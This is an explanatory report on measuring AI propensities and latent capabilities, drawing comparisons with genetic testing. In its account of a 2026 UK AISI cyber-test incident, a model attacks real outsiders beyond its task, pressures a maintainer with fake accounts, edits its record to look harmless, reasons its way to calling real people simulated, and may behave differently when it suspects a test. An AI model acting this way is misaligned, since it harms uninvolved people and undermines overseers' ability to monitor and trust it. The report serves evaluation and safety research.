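To estimate a model's propensity, the researchers had GPT-4.1 assign a band to each question according to a written scale. They then found the value of θ that best explained which questions the model got right. They used easy questions so that a wrong answer would reflect the model's tendency rather than a lack of skill. The four propensities were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge.

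Across 12 models, instructing a model to be more cautious, for example, usually moved the estimates in the expected direction, but one model's measured introversion hardly changed. Without any instructions, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale.

The researchers then tested whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. They trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, first from the skills each question required and then from both those skills and the question's propensity bands. They scored the predictions by how often the program ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On six existing tests, including law-school and civil-service exams, adding propensities raised this score by 0.019 when the program had not trained on the test. When it had trained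 on questions from the same tests, the gain was 0.0015, too small to distinguish from chance.

These gains are modest, and they support a narrower claim than the paper makes. The program's inputs described the questions but didn't include each model's estimated θ. The results therefore suggest that propensity bands are useful information about a task, but they don't directly show that a propensity measured on one test carries over to another. None of the four propensities is especially dangerous. The approach might also work for deception, but someone would first have to write a scale for it.

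### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) offers a more philosophical account. (José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote both papers.) It treats capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which are properties that concern what would happen under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. To measure its fragility, an engineer would vary the force of a blow and record which blows break the glass.

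On this account, a capability is a disposition that varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of steps in a calculation. A propensity varies with incentives and cues, such as whether a user gives a moral reason for a harmful request or whether anyone seems to be watching. In both cases, the thing to measure is a whole curve or surface:

P(behaviour | conditions, properties of the system)

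A score reduces that curve to one number. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to measuring the temperature of tea with a random collection of indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. If five out of eight react, the tea is "62.5%" hot. That number tends to rise with the temperature, but it also depends on which objects happened to be available. They object similarly to tests in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, because one success shows that the behaviour is possible but not whether it occurs only in contrived situations.

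They propose four steps:

1. Define the system. A model with safety filters is like a glass in a padded box, and a test of the two together does not measure the glass alone.
2. Propose which conditions cause the behaviour to become more or less likely.
3. Put those conditions on a scale before testing, without using the model's own failures to define what is difficult.
4. Vary the conditions and record how the probability of the behaviour changes.

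For behaviour that is too dangerous to test, Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring the curve on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extending it, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. This is the most speculative part of the proposal. Engineers have well-tested theories of how materials fail, but Voudouris and colleagues admit that no such theory yet exists for AI. Their paper gives illustrative examples but reports no experiments.

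With such a curve, researchers could also calculate a rate for real use:

overall rate = sum of (share of queries under each condition × rate under that condition)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives harmful advice once in 1,000 queries when a user pleads an emergency, and once in a million otherwise. If 1% of queries plead an emergency, the overall rate is about 11 per million. If that share rises to 5%, the rate rises to about 51 per million, even though the model is the same.

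### When use changes after release

The main objection to any forecast from past conversations is that people use a new model differently, because it can do more, because it comes with new tools, or because they have learned what works. Attackers are the hardest case because they don't send random queries, and when one attempt fails they change the next. The experiments in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* did not include attackers who adapt in this way.

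Williams and colleagues have some evidence that ordinary changes in use matter less than one might expect. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own users and from GPT-5.2's users. With a perfect simulation of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The success of WildChat also suggests that everyday chats change slowly. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only about three months apart, and WildChat failed mainly on the tool-based work that is becoming more common. The researchers also warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

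Using newer conversations could improve these forecasts. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though changes to the model's instructions during the same weeks may explain some of the variation. OpenAI now suggests replaying the most recent conversations available.

A developer can also keep updating the forecast after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* proposes tracking the highest elicitation probabilities in real traffic to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. A developer who knew the behaviour's rates under different conditions could recalculate the overall rate as the mix of queries changed, but could not account for a tool or type of request that nobody had tested.

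All of these replies depend on seeing how people use the model. OpenAI can do that for ChatGPT, but not for a copy of gpt-oss that someone has retrained and runs on their own computers.

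## The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 test: when the model may recognise the test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test under conditions far from ordinary use, and the model's actions affected people who had no part in the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer (one of the people who decide which changes to accept) to approve it. The maintainer refused. This incident is separate from the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed the same month.

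### Nine runs out of 43

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to find a protected piece of data. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, the testers deliberately gave them internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. No model broke out of its isolated environment, since the environment already allowed internet access.

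In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, two of them in one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it credits this more to human vigilance than to any technical barrier.

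Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with a margin of error of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. They were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one sustained line of activity. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than this range.

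The test itself made the behaviour more likely. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. But these conditions don't fully explain the behaviour, because Mythos 5 also went beyond the task in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incident to weak operational security and two faults in the company's models: biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had reported signs of the second fault before the incident. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and its internal activity suggested that it registered them as transgressions. The company still rated the model's overall behaviour as roughly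 comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's.

### Would it have stopped if it had known?

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. One explanation is that it made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known they were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the attack.

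A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when its record of a task grows too long, it writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and inserted up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainers were not among the exercise's authorised targets and that an attack would have consequences for real people. The model then resumed work from the edited summary, while a simulator with no internet access generated fake results for its commands.

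With about four of the clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section stating that the accounts were real and instructing the model not to attack them. It still attacked them in 3 of 25 runs.

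Facts about the target had no visible effect, while an explicit ban cut the rate from 100% to 12%. The 12% is still alarming, but the experiment made the ban harder to follow because the summary still listed the attack among the next steps. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that such limits would usually come from the user's or developer's instructions, which might carry more weight than a summary. Their count also includes runs in which the model only prepared an attack.

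Five other models, three from Anthropic (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), also frequently continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent in the others. Opus 5.5 did not attack.

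### Reasons that all point one way

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion would let it continue the task. They asked it whether the maintainer was real and checked its answers for 15 kinds of invalid argument. In 90% of the answers, it cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers do. In 12%, it cited the computer's clock, which showed the correct year, 2026. It also argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a real stranger, so this stranger could not be real.

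Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A model that was poor at weighing evidence should sometimes err in the other direction. Weaker Anthropic models also made fewer of these arguments, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. It could have been responding to new evidence, so the researchers had Opus 5 review what the simulator had shown Mythos 5 in 25 runs. Opus 5 judged that the evidence pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, towards a link in one, and neither way in six. This makes new evidence a less likely explanation, although Opus 5 was also one of the models under study. The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded conclusions that help to complete tasks, whether or not they are true, but they don't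 have the information about Anthropic's training needed to check.

### A hundred invented scenarios

A replay begins with an attack already under way, so it cannot show how often a model would start one. To measure that, Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target and a record of earlier failed attempts. They counted how often a model then delivered malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

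| Model | Runs | Delivered an attack | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
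| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Both models had a rate of zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly found it impractical. A more capable model with the same tendencies as GPT-5.5 might overcome the practical obstacles, and the rates were higher in the two later OpenAI models. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

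Anthropic had rated the behaviour of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 as roughly comparable, but their rates in this test were 60% and 8%. Even allowing for the runs that ended early, the company's general assessment gave little indication of so large a difference.

The same model's rates vary widely between tests. Mythos 5.1 delivered an attack in about one in 300 runs here, but it frequently continued the attack in the replays. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* mentions separate Anthropic simulations in which about 30% of Mythos 5.1's runs included severely harmful actions, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. The tests start from different points and define harm differently, so no single rate measures the model's propensity.

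### Two suspicions with opposite effects

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in the 100 scenarios, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the gain is real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

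Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It may show in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls a model evaluation-invariant if it behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Awareness would not make a test of such a model less valuable.

Models can find plenty of clues that they are being tested. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an April 2026 experiment in which an AI agent in one of the institute's isolated environments identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

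If the model concludes that its surroundings are simulated, it may treat an attack as harmless and carry it out more often than it would in real use. If it concludes that the testers are judging its conduct, it may hold back and so look safer than it is. Both can happen in the same test.

GPT-6 Astra shows the first problem most clearly. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, though its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. The researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason.

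The second problem hardly affects the results for Mythos 5. Only 2% of its runs contained reasoning that the task might be an alignment test, which checks a model's conduct and not just its skill.

### How much difference does awareness make?

Researchers have several ways to look for awareness of being tested, and these can give very different results. The simplest is to read the model's reasoning, which produced the 2% figure for Mythos 5, but this misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. Another is to ask the model afterwards what the task was for. In 45% of cases, Mythos 5 then said it was at least partly an alignment test. That figure may overstate awareness during the task, because the question can prompt the model to consider the possibility for the first time.

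A third way is to examine the model's internal activity. According to cheema's description of Anthropic's procedure, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

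These figures show how common awareness is. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says little or nothing about its effect, either whether it makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Both matter because the observed rate is an average over runs in which the model suspects a test of its conduct and runs in which it does not. The most pessimistic assumption is that a model never misbehaves when it suspects such a test. If *s* is the share of runs in which it does suspect one, then:

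rate when it does not suspect a test = observed rate / (1 − *s*)

For Mythos 5, with an observed rate of 60% and *s* at 2%, the correction raises the rate only to 61%. The correction can be much larger for a model that often suspects a test. As an invented example, if Opus 5.5 had suspected a test in 90% of its 300 runs, only 30 runs would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Finding no attacks in those 30 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, compared with about 1% if there were none in 300 runs.

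Comparing runs where the model says it might be in a test with runs where it doesn't would give a less pessimistic estimate. But the comparison can mislead, because a model that stops to consider whether an attack is allowed has more opportunity to mention a possible test. The model's caution might then lead it to voice suspicion, and the comparison would wrongly treat the suspicion as the cause of the caution.

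A better approach is to vary the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers can run the same task in more and less realistic versions, or suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Neither method isolates the effect of awareness, since a more realistic version may differ in other ways and suppressing one pattern of activity may disturb others. OpenAI's replays of real conversations reduce awareness without suppressing internal activity, but they contain few situations like the one in July.

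In June 2026 the evaluator METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol but could not obtain a usable figure. A failed measurement like this is not evidence that a model is weak or safe.

### A warning about deployment, or a product of the test?

There are good reasons to treat the incident as a product of unusual conditions. UK AISI stresses that the models it tested are not commercially available in that configuration, and that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. A hacking exercise involves attacking targets, and most of what a model encounters there is simulated. Ordinary customers would also use the models with safeguards on.

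Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some support to this view. It covers four other cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems, all during cybersecurity tests from one outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for closer review and found no other case as serious. But the search mainly covered tests, training and other internal records, and many of those models would have had no way to reach outsiders. The search therefore provides little evidence of how often a customer's agent with open internet access would do something similar.

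The other reading is that the incident is an early warning. Long tasks, internet access and summaries of earlier work are all common in real use, and a customer's task can also turn out to be impossible within the rules. The artificial setting also doesn't explain why Mythos 5 carried on when its notes described the people as real. Models sometimes treat real work as a simulation too, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for this in the company's internal use of its models. They recommend that evaluators take misbehaviour seriously as evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

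Customers' safeguards may also be less reliable than they appear. One of Anthropic's four cases involved Mythos 5, and the company's after-the-fact monitoring would probably not have flagged it, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. When biased reasoning leads a model past its limits, a monitor that relies on that reasoning can miss the violation.

The evidence supports the warning better than it supports any estimate of frequency. The attack had a real target, so the behaviour occurred outside a simulation, but the 21% rate comes from one hard task with open internet access and no filters. Nobody has published the rate for the same model with its safeguards on and clear limits on its task. The nearest available figure is the 3 in 25 that remained after an explicit ban, and it comes from a simulation that began in the middle of an attack.

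The institute now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block a model's actions as they happen. These changes protect outsiders, but they may also make tests less like real use and easier for a model to recognise.

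## What developers must disclose, what they publish and what they withhold

The public knows what Mythos 5 did in July because the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published detailed accounts. A European code of practice and a Californian law, SB 53, also set out what developers of the most powerful models should report about their tests. Unlike the ACMG's gene list, neither specifies particular results to look for. Both largely let developers choose the tests, and some of the details go to officials instead of the public.

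### The European code

Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act place legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that they could cause harm on a very large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Companies can follow it to demonstrate compliance, though this isn't conclusive proof, or they can comply in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have covered newly released models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to request information, get access to a model or recall it were due to start a year later.

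The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it must assess at least four dangers, which the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The chapter covers propensities as well as capabilities. If either changes materially in a model, its developer must review its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages these risks. The developer should also consider the deployment context, including the software that others may build around the model and the computing power available when the model runs.

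An appendix sets the standard for elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires developers to use methods at least as good as the state of the art and to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Examples of elicitation include fine-tuning, tools, prompting and extra computing time. The effort must match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. A prompt-only test would therefore fall short for a model that anyone can download, but might be enough for a chatbot that runs on the company's servers.

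The code also requires signatories to estimate each systemic risk. The AI Act defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, so a finding that a model can help with a weapon is not enough. The framework must also estimate when the developer expects to have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far, and give the assumptions behind the estimate. This is a forecast of capability, which could be accurate even if nobody knew how often the capability would appear in real use.

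Developers send their results to the European Commission's AI Office in a Model Report. They also send the Office their unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it, and the Office must keep confidential information secret. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that a Model Report must include a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave, which officials can compare with a measured propensity. Developers publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

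### California's SB 53

SB 53 is mandatory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, it took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that break it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

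Every such developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the basic contents include the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, report the results and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. They can put all of this in an ordinary model report.

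Nothing on that list requires a developer to describe how it elicited the model's capabilities. One company could comply by publishing a full account of how it fine-tuned the model, and another by publishing a paragraph stating that it found no catastrophic risk, but a reader could learn far more from the full account.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. The description is a useful safeguard because readers at least learn that something is missing.

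The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). In the report, the developer briefly describes the incident in plain language and says whether it involved internal use of a model. The state may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the public can't obtain them through a records request, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

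The definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception that happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out. A tendency seen only in such tests therefore belongs, if anywhere, in the summary of risk assessments. That seems reasonable for a law about incidents, but it means the public learns of most latent tendencies only if the developer decides to describe them.

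### What developers publish

McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting biology and chemistry evaluations in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) because existing reports often contained too little information for outsiders to judge an evaluation's quality. The standard is a checklist of 28 criteria in six categories: the test's relevance to a real threat, its construction and scoring, the elicitation, the model's performance, the comparison with people, and the interpretation of the result. Under it, developers should state, among other things, which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active and how uncertain the score is.

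*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the checklist to three model reports from spring 2025. All three predate the standard, so the comparison shows what developers chose to report without it. The paper also notes that several developers already give more detail to government institutes than to the public. Publishing more of that detail would let other experts find mistakes in the methods.

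Omitting a small detail, such as the number of attempts a model had at each task, can make a score hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies reported about elicitation for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One entry mentions results for which a model had five attempts at each task. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. A reader who sees only "67%" might take it for the success rate of a single attempt.

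OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which informed the company's decision to publish the weights, does well on most of STREAM's categories. It is weakest on interpretation, because OpenAI withheld the scores at which a model would count as "High".

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives an unusually full account of elicitation, although it is a research post and not a model report. It describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview developed against encryption methods. One is against AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview's attack on seven rounds is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it is still impractical because it requires about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted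 with the same key.

At first the model wouldn't try, and it ended its early runs by concluding that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then redesigned its working procedure and found some new ideas for an attack on six rounds. The researcher suggested seven rounds and, over the next three days, sent only three more substantive messages, all encouragement or instructions not to change the target, with no cryptography in them. A tester who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model could not improve on published attacks.

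Anthropic published the prompts with their typing errors, the model's reasoning when it found the central idea of the attack, and the cost, about $100,000. From these, others can tell that repeating the result would take a good deal of money, persistence and access to the model, but apparently little expertise. Checking the attack was harder, but after nearly a month two researchers were confident that it was correct.

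| | OpenAI on gpt-oss and biology | Anthropic on Mythos Preview and AES |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Fine-tuning and a browser, described in detail | Prompts, working set-up and cost published |
| Safeguards | Refusals trained away | Not discussed in the post |
| Uncertainty | Comparisons with other models and experts; threshold for "High" withheld | Speed-up given as a range |
| Deployment | Judged to add little risk beyond existing open models | No production system affected |

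The uncertainty about AES is slightly larger than the range shows. Nobody can run the whole seven-round attack, so Anthropic measured parts of it and projected the total (The Hacker News, 2026).

Neither developer estimated how often users would bring out the capability. OpenAI has forecast such rates only for more common misbehaviour. Developers more often restrict who can use dangerous capabilities and announce the restriction. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. It would at first limit the strongest of these capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Outsiders can learn about the deployment context from such a label, but how much they learn about the capability depends on whether they know the criteria for assigning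 it.

Moonshot, by contrast, published the hacking score of the unfiltered Kimi K3.1 Pro, which many developers would have withheld. The score gives outsiders a rough idea of how much better at hacking the released weights might become with retraining.

### HAWK: a weakness published in full

The other attack in Anthropic's post was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a browser check that a website is authentic. A large quantum computer could break most of the signatures now in use, so in 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers to propose additional replacements. HAWK was one of nine candidates that reached the third round in May 2026.

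HAWK's designers start from a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and disguise it with a secret transformation. An attacker has to find a transformation that works. Two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already shown that finding a certain extra symmetry in the lattice would make this much easier. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry, and developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours in total.

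*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that an attacker can recover a key by repeatedly finding the shortest vector (the shortest step between two points) in lattices of dimension *n*/2 + 1, which is 257 for HAWK-512. The difficulty of finding such a vector grows exponentially with the dimension, so a smaller lattice greatly reduces the work.

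| Version | Estimated work before | Estimated work after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version meant as a target | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | About 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | About 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | About 8 × 10³¹ times |

Anthropic's claim that the attack cut HAWK's key strength "in half" is slightly imprecise. The attack roughly halves the block size, which determines how much computation the hardest step takes, while the exponents in the table fall by 28% to 41%. The two larger versions, which were proposed as standards, are still far too hard for any attacker to break. But HAWK's appeal was its efficiency, and restoring the intended security would have meant doubling the size of the keys. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

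Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and shared advance copies with the US government and industry. It then released the paper and working code together. The code recovers a HAWK-256 key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, then signs a message with the key to show that it works. Anyone with such a server can check the result without trusting Anthropic. Full disclosure harmed no users, because nobody had deployed HAWK.

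In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the method's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. Van Gent thought in hindsight that only "one modest step" had been missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. That suggests others would soon have found the weakness even if it had been kept secret, although anyone who had heard of Anthropic's attack already had the valuable hint that one existed.

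Anthropic ended its July post by asking what researchers should do when a model finds a weakness in a system that people depend on.

### The findings of December 2026

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US government and AI companies began private talks in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption.

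The public learned of this on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies added that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It did not name the affected systems or describe the discoveries (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

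Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement with a little more detail. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they are as old as the cryptography itself. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, restricted access to the findings, and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

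People can infer some of what the companies withheld. The NSA tells operators to remove several older methods, including some that secure websites, though it doesn't describe them as broken. It also allows longer versions of old methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, however, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as confirming that his company had been briefed and advising people to assume the warning covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common older families. His advice is sensible for someone planning an upgrade, but it isn't evidence that anyone can break 3,072-bit RSA, and outsiders can't check whether anyone can.

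The secret findings are easy to confuse with work that Anthropic published on 30 November, but the two are unrelated, according to the joint statement. The published work describes a possible quantum attack on certain structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. Anthropic showed these results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them. Publication created little danger because the attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

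VandeHei's account of the secret work is more striking than the companies' own. He reports that they have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they are right, this is a latent capability that nobody has fully elicited, and the obvious test is to try it with that much computing power. It is also the test the government has most reason to prevent, because a successful result would itself be a dangerous secret.

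### A request to pause

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports, citing two anonymous sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The sources said Google nearly stopped this work in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The joint statement does not mention a request or a pause, and VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied.

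The same sources said the NSA was considering permanent rules. Under them, people in the AI industry might need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency might see significant results first, and companies might have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

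The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser partly agrees. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she supports close coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to fix a system. But she argues against slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because it has survived many attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematics to one country or a few companies. If American researchers stop, others may find the same weaknesses and keep them secret. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as Fortune disclosed beside the article, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

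HAWK gives her view some support, since a human reached a similar result within days. The pause may also be eroding the American lead over China. One of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Taken literally, these figures mean the pause has already used up about two-thirds of that lead, but the comparison is crude because the 90 days refers to models' general ability, not their skill at breaking codes.

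The case for a pause rests on two problems with her distinction. First, an unpublished attack can be stolen, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China might steal one, so withholding a discovery protects less than not making it. Second, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Moving to new standards will protect future messages, but those already collected will stay secret only until someone has a working attack.

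A pause provides that time only if American companies are well ahead of everyone else. Most of the steps in the HAWK attack were already in published papers, which helps explain how a human found it so quickly. The same may be true of the December findings, depending on how close other researchers are. The people who have seen the withheld methods are best placed to judge that.

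## Where the two kinds of test agree and where they differ

A result of 37 repeats in the Huntington's gene and a high score on a hacking test both show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Geneticists have worked on this problem for a century. What they have learned about counting and measuring applies almost unchanged to AI models, but much less well where an attacker or the model itself can respond to the test.

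The table gives a verdict on whether each difference makes a latent capability more or less serious than a variant with reduced penetrance.

| Point of comparison | Predictive genetic test | AI evaluation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a positive result | Chance of disease by a given age | Chance of the behaviour in a given period and deployment context | Carries over |
| Group or context counted | Penetrance is higher in patients' families than among volunteers | A model attacks often in one test and rarely in another | Carries over |
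| Modifiers | A second variant or a treatment can decide the outcome | An instruction, a tool or a filter can decide it | Carries over |
| Error near a threshold | 39 repeats or 40 | Just below a danger level or just above it | Carries over, with less settled thresholds |
| False positives | A misread variant | A skill that the test itself taught | Carries over in part |
| Stability | The inherited variant hardly changes | People retrain models and add tools | More serious for open weights, less for hosted models |
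| Deliberate triggering | Nobody tries to make a carrier ill | Some users try to bring out harm | More serious |
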